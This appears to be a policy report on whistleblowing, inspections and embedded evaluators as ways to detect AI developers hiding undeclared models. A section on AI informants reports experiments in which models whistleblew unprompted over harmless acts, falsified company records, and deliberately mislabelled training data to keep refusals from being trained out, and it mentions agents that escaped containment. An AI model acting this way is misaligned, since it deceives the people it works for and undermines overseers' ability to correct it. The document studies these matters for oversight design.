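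The researchers' letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, went to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies. The letter and their posts on social media describe three different situations:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them.
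- Balesni said the company told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he consulted his managers, worked in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.
- Wang said that the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The letter says that she opened a sensitive message by accident, because her inbox mixed the two accounts, and told the executive within minutes.

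All three denied being the source for The Information's article. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Sinkewicz (2026) writes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that The Wall Street Journal first reported the allegation that the three shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

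Disappearing messages may explain why OpenAI became suspicious, but they don't prove a leak. They also leave the researchers with less evidence to clear themselves. Greenblatt had worked on the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI's invitation, so messages to him about it could have been part of Korbak's job, though messages about the design of an unreleased model probably would not have been.

The two sides may also disagree more about the rules than about the events. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say it was still working some of them out. Balesni acknowledges sharing edited materials, but the company may have considered the edited versions sensitive too. The materials and the policies in force at the time would largely settle this. Casar and the other House Democrats gave OpenAI until 13 November to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified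 dismissal.

The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom the authorities accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had recent reason to worry about leaks. But a company can protect its secrets and still tell employees in writing which rule they broke.

The Fortune commentary says that OpenAI "reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators". Korbak's account supports this and Balesni's partly does, but Wang described a different reason, and OpenAI denies that the dismissals were for speaking out. METR's report can't resolve the matter because it came out in August, before the dismissals.

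The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the three said that they had disclosed nothing secret and that their contacts with outsiders were part of their work. This is therefore not a proven case of retaliation for a tip.

The dismissals could still discourage tips. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The letter says former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Its writers have a grievance against OpenAI, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is, but an employee who read about the phone checks would have good reason to be careful. Such caution could also deprive overseers of ordinary conversations with staff, from which evaluators learn a great deal.

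### Published whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. SB 53 does not require companies to publish these policies.

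Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets outsiders check whether it covers contractors, who investigates a complaint about an executive, and whether staff may go to a regulator first. It doesn't guarantee that employees know what they are allowed to do. OpenAI's policy had been public for almost two years when the company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who asked it, among other things, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A procedure for reporting wrongdoing may be little help to an employee who wants to know what they can tell an evaluator in their ordinary work.

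There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many employees of any frontier developer know their company's policy. Heese and Leonelli observe that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes, which is a reason not to assume that most know their company's policy. An outside body could find out by running an anonymous survey that asks staff where they would send a report about an undeclared model. Asking whether they would send one would be much less informative, because people predicted their own behaviour badly in Bocchiaro and colleagues' experiment.

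## How the number of people who know affects the chance of a tip

A secret seems much more likely to get out if 200 people know it than if five do. The size of the difference depends on how likely each person is to talk, and there have been too few disclosures from AI companies to estimate that. A simple formula can still show how different values would affect the chance of a tip.

Suppose that n people know of a hidden model and that each has the same chance, q, of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that any one of them stays silent is 1 − q, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − q)ⁿ. Therefore:

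chance of at least one report in a year = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 5% with 5 people, 18% with 20 and 87% with 200. Keeping the secret for longer has the same effect as sharing it with more people. With 20 people, the chance of a report over five years is 63%, the same as with 100 people over one year.

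### Leak rates from exposed secrets

The 1% is only an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the figure from real secrets, in order to test whether claims such as a faked moon landing could be true when so many people would have had to keep quiet. Grimes used a slightly different formula:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people keeping it, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a year, deliberately or by accident. The term φ combines everyone's chances into a yearly rate of exposure. The results are close to those of the simpler formula for small groups but lower for large ones, because Grimes treats φ as a rate although it can never exceed 1. The formula never puts the chance of exposure in the first year above 63%, even if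 a million people know the secret.

Grimes took p from three American scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out:

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's (NSA's) mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African American men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
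| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates, the one most favorable to the conspirators. Even at that rate, a secret known to about 2,500 people would have a 5% chance of coming out within five years. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a faked moon landing, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in under four years.

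These rates are far below 1%, and the difference matters enormously for a secret that only a few people know. The table applies the simpler formula to a hidden AI model and gives the chance of at least one report in a year:

| People who know | Grimes's lowest rate | Grimes's highest rate | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 5% | 87% |
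| 2,000 | 0.8% | 39% | Over 99.9% |

An overseer who knew that exactly 200 people shared a secret could therefore consider a tip either almost certain or extremely unlikely, depending on the rate it assumed.

### What is wrong with the estimates

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader, nmrqip (2016), reported in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes's formula was wrong. When conspirators died, the formula lowered the chance that the secret had already come out, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*. The results above did not change because they assume a constant number of people.

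The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases were too few to support a general rate, especially since one gave a figure over 50 times higher than the others. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that nobody knows how many conspiracies have never come out, so the sample, like surveys of exposed fraud, leaves out those that stayed secret. If two similar programmes had stayed secret for every one like PRISM, the true leak rate would be about a third of Grimes's estimate.

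Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make p too high but thought that his other, cautious choices more than offset this. The most important was to count nearly everyone at an institution as knowing the secret. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 of them had known about the programme, the estimate of p would be 100 times higher. Hagen similarly argues that perhaps a few hundred people, not 411,000, could have revealed a moon landing hoax. Grimes's rates are therefore probably too low for a group in which everyone knows the secret, but using exposed cases pushes the rates up, and nobody can tell which effect is larger.

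Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who observed that none of the people who exposed the three scandals had taken part in them. Edward Snowden came across the surveillance as a contractor, Peter Buxtun heard of the syphilis study through a job at the Public Health Service, and Frederic Whitehurst discovered bad forensic work by colleagues at the FBI. The chance of a tip therefore depends on how many people are in a position to find out, including newcomers like an engineer who has just joined the training team.

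A single leak does not always end a conspiracy, though Grimes assumed it would. FBI superiors ignored the hundreds of letters Whitehurst wrote to them between 1992 and 1997, and the Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals. In both cases the information was available for years before anyone with the power to act on it did so.

A secret can also come out too late to matter. Hagen quotes the philosopher David Coady, who argues that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. For example, a developer might want to hide a model for six months while it trains a successor. If 20 people knew and each had a 1% yearly chance of reporting it, the chance of a tip within those six months would be about 10%.

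### Colleagues do not decide independently

Leaks from a secret project are seldom independent events, though Grimes still treated them that way in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). Managers pick people they trust, which lowers everyone's chance of reporting, and divide the work so that few people see all of it. Those who do see it have the same employer and similar contracts, so whatever frightens one of them probably frightens the rest.

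Suppose that on half of all secret projects each person has a 2% chance of reporting in a year, and on the other half nobody would ever report. The average is still 1%, but a project known to 200 people has only a 49% chance of producing a report, compared with 87% if each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting. With five people, the chance is about 5% in both cases. Shared loyalty and fear therefore make the most difference on large projects, where the simple formula gives the highest chance of a report.

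Conditions that everyone shares can also make people more willing to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if exposing it brings its members large rewards and little harm. Years without a defector are a reason to doubt that such a conspiracy exists. The paper uses Snowden as an example of someone for whom the rewards outweighed serious personal harm. That is easy to conclude now that he has spoken, but would have been hard to predict.

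By this standard, insiders at an AI developer are not very likely to reveal what it conceals. Employees can have millions of dollars in shares at stake, and neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers an award for tips. The lack of any public tip about an undeclared model is therefore only weak evidence that no such model exists.

### Two secret weapons programmes

The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme for years, even though tens of thousands of people worked for the agency that ran it. The agency, Biopreparat, was created in 1974, developed the weapons behind a civilian front and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Western governments had grounds for suspicion from 1979, when anthrax spores escaped in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments still badly underestimated the programme until 1989,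 when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist, defected to Britain and revealed that it was ten times larger than they had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, the agency's second most senior scientist, confirmed this after defecting in 1992.

Biopreparat had by then operated for 15 years. At Grimes's lowest rate, a secret kept by 30,000 people would have an 82% chance of coming out in that time, so its survival is only a little surprising. At the highest rate, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in three million. The case shows that having many employees does not guarantee an early tip, at least in a country that punished disloyalty harshly and made it hard to leave. It doesn't prove that the lowest rate is right, because many of the staff probably did not know what their work was for.

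Iraq had to hide its weapons from inspectors who were already in the country. It began mass-producing anthrax bacteria at Al Hakam in 1989, and the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) started inspections in 1991. According to the Middle East Policy Council, UN officials said they had always suspected the site but had followed many false leads. UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995. On 1 July, Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk, but did not admit putting them into weapons.

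Inspectors forced Iraq to admit to the central part of its biological programme a few weeks before the best-known tip. The admission came about six years after mass production began and four years after the inspectors arrived. The tip came from Hussein Kamel, a general and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who defected to Jordan in August. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that its chairman and other inspectors interviewed Kamel for about three hours on 22 August. Because Iraq's admission came first, Kamel should not be credited with discovering the programme.

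Kamel's defection still added a great deal. According to an interview published by PBS, Saddam Hussein expected Kamel to expose the concealment, so he had inspectors taken to Kamel's chicken farm, where they received containers full of weapons documents that Iraq claimed to have only just found. The inspectors needed months to go through them. In October, the British government told Parliament that the inspectors' latest reports drew on useful information from Kamel and described Iraq's release of the documents (Hansard, 1995).

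Part of the benefit of Kamel's defection came from Iraq's fear of what he would reveal. An AI developer might likewise declare a hidden model once it learned that a well-informed employee had gone to the overseer. It might also delete the evidence if it had time.

Pasechnik, Alibekov and Kamel all held senior positions and could each describe much more than a typical technician. The formula weights everyone equally, but one senior informant may be more useful than hundreds of people who each know a fragment.

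### Who would know of an undeclared AI model

An AI developer's staff might know of an internal model because they trained it, maintain its servers, use it every day or approved the spending on it. Far fewer may know that the company has not declared it. Suppose that 200 people use the engineer's model but only 10 know about the omission. Only those 10 can knowingly report concealment. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one report is about 10%, compared with 87% if all 200 knew. If the company had to show its staff the list of models it had declared, the other 190 could notice the omission too, without anyone new learning that the model exists.

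Axios found more than two dozen people to discuss unreleased models, so knowledge of these models does not currently seem confined to tiny groups. But a company that wanted to hide a model would presumably tell fewer people about it than about an ordinary product in development.

Tight security can make a tip less likely by reducing the number of people who know. An AI developer has good reason to restrict access to its most capable models, since thieves and foreign governments want to steal the weights. But if each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting, cutting their number from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one report from 87% to 18%. Access records also let the company trace a leak to the few people who opened a file, which probably makes each of them less willing to talk. An overseer that demands better security may therefore receive fewer tips, even if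 the developer doesn't want to hide anything.

### When AI agents replace staff

Automation could reduce the number of witnesses much further. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. People who seize power have so far needed many others to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems capable of replacing these helpers would remove this check, and that the leaders of AI companies are among those who might exploit this.

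Hiding a model requires much less help than a coup, so automation could sooner make it possible without human witnesses. If AI agents took over most of the work and the number of people who knew fell from 200 to 20, each person's yearly chance of reporting would have to rise from 1% to 9.6% to keep the overall chance of a tip at 87%. With five people, it would have to rise to 33%.

Developers increasingly give coding and research work to AI agents (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026), but nobody has published how many people remain on any internal project. People may stay on as supervisors, and someone who supervises 50 agents could see more of a project than an engineer who wrote one part of it. The agents' logs would also be useful evidence if the overseer knew to ask for them.

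### AI systems as informants

If AI agents replace human witnesses, they might also be able to report what they see. Anthropic tested models with Petri, a tool in which one AI system simulates a workplace and examines how another behaves there. The researchers gave models routine work at fictional organisations, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report it without being asked.

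The AI models were more likely to blow the whistle when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom to act, when the organisation's leaders were involved and when the wrongdoing was serious. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 for whistleblowing in the original scenario and GPT-5 about 0.25. With less freedom to act, GPT-5 scored below 0.05. Both models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is relevant to cases where a company's leaders are hiding a model.

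The models were also poor judges of what to report. Some tried to expose organisations for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean, even though the scenarios stated that these acts were harmless. Anthropic concluded that whistleblowing was not generally appropriate for current systems, because they often see only part of a situation and misunderstand it, and could leak private information. If a developer's agents carried out 100,000 tasks a day, they would send ten false reports a day even with an error rate of one in 10,000.

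Newer models have been inconsistent about reporting wrongdoing. Lynch and colleagues simulated the closure of a start-up whose founder had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide the payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 relabelled the payment in the company's records but refused to invent board approval for it. In another, it sent the facts to the lawyer handling the closure and warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop. In 20 runs each, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. An agent that alters records is worse for an overseer than one that stays silent, because it destroys evidence that an inspector might have found.

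Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it happens in real use. The differences between runs show that copies of one model can act differently on much the same facts. But the copies share the same training, so a thousand of them are far from equivalent to a thousand independent witnesses.

An AI system might also slant a report to bring about a particular outcome. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether an AI system had followed its operator's instructions when it had refused them on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 17%. The researchers had picked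 cases that Claude models tend to care about, and models from other companies changed their answers much less. Still, an overseer could not assume that an AI informant's report was accurate.

The developer's control over the model is a greater obstacle. The developer decides how to train the model, what instructions to give it and whether it can send messages outside the company. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already forbids them from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)", as Lynch and colleagues point out. Under Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude should raise concerns or decline a task. The mistakes in the tests are a good reason for such rules, but the rules also mean that a developer needs no special effort to stop its models from reporting a hidden project.

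Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI systems should nevertheless be able to report the companies that make them, within strict rules. A system could send reports only through authorised channels. Someone would check that it had legitimate access to the information and that reliable evidence did not contradict its claim. Only designated investigators could learn which system had sent the report. Reports would normally go to the company's compliance staff first, and would reach an independent auditor or regulator only if the matter was urgent or the company failed to respond.

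This would filter out many mistaken reports, but it would have the usual weakness of internal channels if the company's leaders were hiding the model. A pseudonym would also give little protection to a system whose developer can read its logs and retrain it. Slavkovik and colleagues recognise that producers can monitor and modify their systems and have little incentive to build systems that could report them. They acknowledge that their proposal is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing.

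An engineer could build such a reporting function without the company's approval. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether the EU's whistleblower directive would protect someone who delegated a report to a machine, and who would be liable if the machine were wrong. Until the law settles these questions, the engineer would be safer sending the tip personally.

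## How overseers could act on tips, alone or with inspections

If an overseer inspects a developer only after a tip, the developer can infer from every inspection that someone has talked. Keeping the source's name secret would then do little to protect an engineer who reported an undeclared model, because management could work out who knew about it.

### Why an overseer should sometimes inspect without a tip

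Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analysed this problem as a game with three players. A principal wants to stop misconduct, an agent may commit it, and a monitor sees what the agent does and can report it. The principal cannot verify the report before acting on it. With an overseer, a developer and an engineer in these roles, the game goes as follows:

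1. The overseer settles on a policy, which is how often it will inspect if the engineer reports something and how often if the engineer doesn't.
2. The developer decides whether to hide a model, and threatens to dismiss the engineer if inspectors come.
3. The engineer reports or stays silent.
4. The inspectors come or stay away. The developer sees which, but does not see what the engineer did.

Suppose the overseer inspects after every tip and never otherwise. Under the developer's threat, engineers are then punished if, and only if, they report. If the threat works, nobody reports, no inspectors come and the developer never has to dismiss anyone. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to information stops receiving it.

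Overseers who sometimes inspect without a tip undermine a developer's threat to dismiss engineers if it is inspected. The developer must either dismiss engineers who said nothing, which is expensive, or let inspections pass without punishing anyone, in which case its staff will stop believing the threat.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any quarter that someone at the developer sends a tip. The overseer inspects in 90% of the quarters when it has a tip and in 30% of those when it doesn't. When inspectors arrive, the developer can calculate:

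chance that someone talked = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%

Without the extra inspections, it would be 100%. Suppose dismissing an engineer costs the developer $2 million in legal fees and lost work. The threat then costs the developer an average of $600,000 a quarter (30% of $2 million), even if nobody reports anything. If hiding the model is worth $400,000 a quarter, the developer would do better to stop hiding it. But a frontier developer might gain far more than that from a hidden model, in which case the overseer would also need to make retaliation more expensive.

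This kind of cover takes up inspectors' time, since three of every four inspections in the example follow no tip. The overseer could get the same 25% with a third fewer inspections by visiting in 60% of the quarters with a tip and 20% of those without, but it would leave 40% of tips without an inspection that quarter. Ignoring tips is hard to defend if a hidden model may be writing flawed code, so an AI overseer would probably do better to make the extra visits. Legally requiring developers to preserve their logs would also help, because the overseer could then hold some tips until its next routine visit without losing the evidence.

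In the model, silence is also poor evidence of innocence, because an overseer that hears nothing may be dealing with an honest developer or with one whose threats keep staff quiet. More tips don't necessarily mean more wrongdoing either. If ten developers were hiding models and better protection raised the number whose staff reported it from one to five, tips would increase fivefold while concealment stayed the same. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a principal can still use unverifiable reports to judge its policies, as long as it accounts for how each policy affects what people are willing to report.

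Inspections don't hide the source of a tip if the inspectors behave differently after receiving it. If a team that normally asks for a general tour goes straight to one cluster, it gives its source away. The inspectors would have to request the same kinds of records at every visit. They could also interview 40 people and ask each to name every model they had used in the past month. The engineer could then reveal the model in an interview that looked like the other 39.

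Chassang and Padró i Miquel's game has only one potential whistleblower. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models several witnesses who each risk retaliation and may have private reasons to like or dislike the accused. In this model, if accusations are added up to decide whether someone has committed at least one offence, and a conviction brings severe punishment, the witnesses' reports can become almost uninformative and offences frequent. An overseer could reduce this risk by using tips to choose where to look and basing any penalty on the records its inspectors find.

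### What it takes to confirm a tip

To confirm the engineer's account, an overseer needs the authority to demand records, and it needs technical staff who can compare those records with the computing power the company used. It also needs to interview employees without their managers present. The engineer needs a contact at the overseer whom they can approach without the company's knowledge, and legal protection if the company finds out.

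Members of Congress have recently asked OpenAI for information about incidents, but an individual member cannot issue a subpoena, so these requests depend on the company's willingness to answer. In a letter to Sam Altman, Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had taken three weeks to answer questions about its cybersecurity incidents and had still not released the logs Casar asked for. A week later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, after Time magazine quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

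In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53, but developers send their risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, so an investigator would have to compare the engineer's tip with summaries that another office holds. LawAI recommends that the two offices work closely together and says both need access to specialised expertise. It also warns that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

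The attorney general is in a stronger position if the engineer reports a violation, because the report gives the office a reason to investigate. But LawAI notes that neither office has to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline refers calls to whichever authority seems appropriate, so the engineer may not know who will read the tip.

The attorney general has additional influence over OpenAI. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A tip that the board had approved a concealed model for commercial reasons would be directly relevant to that promise. The agreements do not bind any other developer.

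The European Union's AI Office has more of the powers an overseer needs. The AI Act lets the European Commission, of which the office is part, demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. But because many of the Act's duties begin only when a model goes on the market, a company might argue that the engineer's model is outside the office's authority. The Act's provisions on these investigations also deal mainly with documents and access to models, and barely cover interviewing staff.

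### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators such as METR have technical skill that most public bodies lack, but they depend on companies for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for AI models calls for companies to give "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

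On 12 September 2026 Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", according to the Fortune commentary by Koch and two colleagues. About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was that each participating company would work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so a developer that broke them could expect criticism but not a legal penalty.

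Anthropic also signed the accord. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

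OpenAI's arrangement, which it set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, is narrower. It involves four organisations:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
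- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

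The terms would make it hard for the engineer to tip off an assessor. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who tried to reveal a model OpenAI had hidden would therefore alert OpenAI. SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators among the people a worker can safely tell. Staff may also be wary even of approved conversations after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

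Publishing the information would be difficult too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce learned of the engineer's model, the committee could hear about it without the public finding out.

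OpenAI did agree to let Transluce report which requests for access the company refused, and to let Apollo explain how redactions or a missing attestation limited its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to show an assessor how it had used its computing power, a regulator would at least know to press for that information. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls well short of what Altman promised. He still welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily.

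The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the risk of letting a company set the scope. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and gave the investigators data on only one week of the agents' activity. METR and Greenblatt learned a great deal about that week, but other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks.

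Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe a more demanding arrangement. Evaluators would assess the company continuously, publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and have a clear way to escalate problems. They would draw on the company's systems, documents and staff, including through meetings and internal messages. They could also use written questionnaires. METR has tried these with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and obtained information missing from the companies' public documents. A questionnaire that asked for every model in internal use would be especially helpful if staff could see the answer, because they could then tell whether the company had left one out.

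Against the four requirements, the possible recipients of the engineer's tip compare as follows:

| Overseer | Authority to demand records | Technical staff | Confidential interviews | Protected contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives required reports, but has no clear power to compel changes | Needs outside expertise | No clear role | For reports of violations only, with no confidentiality rule |
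| California's attorney general | Yes, when investigating a violation | Needs outside expertise | Possible in an investigation | Yes, but with no confidentiality rule |
| EU AI Office | Yes, though its reach over purely internal models is doubtful | Its own staff and appointed experts | Not a focus of the Act's provisions | Anonymous channel, with legal protection for reports of breaches |
| METR at Anthropic | Only by agreement | Yes | Only by agreement | No explicit legal protection in California |
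| Apollo at OpenAI | Only by agreement | Yes | With approved staff | No, because Apollo must involve OpenAI if other staff approach it |

None of the five has everything on the list, but a public body could supply the authority and protection and hire evaluators for their technical skill. The AI Act allows the Commission to do roughly this.

### Where tips belong in oversight

Some people would rely mainly on tips, at least for now. Transformer leans toward this approach, as do Koch and colleagues, because they distrust what companies disclose voluntarily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leans toward it for any regime needed soon. The approach is persuasive where nobody has the power to inspect. But tips depend on someone deciding to speak, and a developer that replaces staff with AI agents will have fewer people who could.

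Others would rely mainly on inspections and technical checks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It therefore recommends giving external evaluators standing access equivalent to an employee's. Blumenthal wants the law to require independent audits. Brundage and colleagues treat tips as a supplement, with bounties for whistleblowers only at their highest level of audit. Anthropic has also chosen to make itself accountable by giving evaluators deep access.

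Supporters of this approach can point out that an inspector doesn't have to wait for an employee to take a risk. But the checks that could find an undeclared model hardly exist yet. The evaluators now inside OpenAI are studying models and training runs that the company chose, and the chip-based and sensor-based methods that Baker and colleagues reviewed are not ready.

An overseer could also be given permanent powers of inspection and use tips to decide where to inspect. LawAI comes closest to this view. Its ideal whistleblower law would let people report every reasonable risk without fear, equip the authorities to investigate those reports, and attach real consequences to violations. Combining tips with inspections would also ease the problem Kwon and Casper identified of regulators not knowing whom to ask.

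Critics could object that this approach brings back the problem Chassang and Padró i Miquel described. If the overseer used its powers only after tips, each inspection would expose a source. It would also have to make routine visits, so in practice the approach would differ from an inspection regime only in emphasis. A small overseer might make few routine visits and use tips to decide where else to inspect. A larger one could account for every developer's computing power each quarter and need tips mainly to find work on rented or secret machines.

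Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon thorough inspection will be possible. Someone who expects reliable accounting of computing power within a year will see less need for tips than someone who expects it to take five. Cost also matters. A hotline is cheap to open but of little use without investigators, and continuous assessment of several companies requires experts whom those companies also want to hire.

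### Protecting secrets while following up tips

Developers have a serious objection to any channel that carries inside information out of the company. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A good tip about a hidden model would contain this kind of information. An overseer that stored such tips about every frontier developer would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign intelligence services.

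One reply is to limit what the whistleblower hands over. The overseer needs to know that the model exists, what the company calls it, where it runs and roughly when it was trained. It doesn't need the weights, and the whistleblower should not copy them. With those facts, inspectors can examine the rest on the company's premises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that embedding evaluators inside a company allows deeper access under stronger security controls, and METR's staff at Anthropic already work on the company's equipment.

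Another is to restrict who can receive a tip. A legislature could name a few officials with security clearances and require them to store reports on separate systems. It matters who grants the clearances. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is understandable in a voluntary pilot. But a company that could screen the recipients of tips could keep out anyone it expected to be difficult. A government agency would have less reason to do so. The list of officials also can't be so short or obscure that an engineer doesn't know whom to call.

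Once an overseer knows about a model, technology can help test it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Google and AVERI approved the software in advance, then put the encrypted weights and questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into. This kept the weights and questions confidential, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

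An overseer could test a hidden model's abilities in the same way without ever holding its weights. It would still need the tip to know the model existed, and it would have to check that the developer put the right model into the enclave, since a developer willing to hide its best model might also submit a weaker one. The inspectors could check this by matching the weights to the training logs, or by giving the model a task that the engineer had seen it complete.
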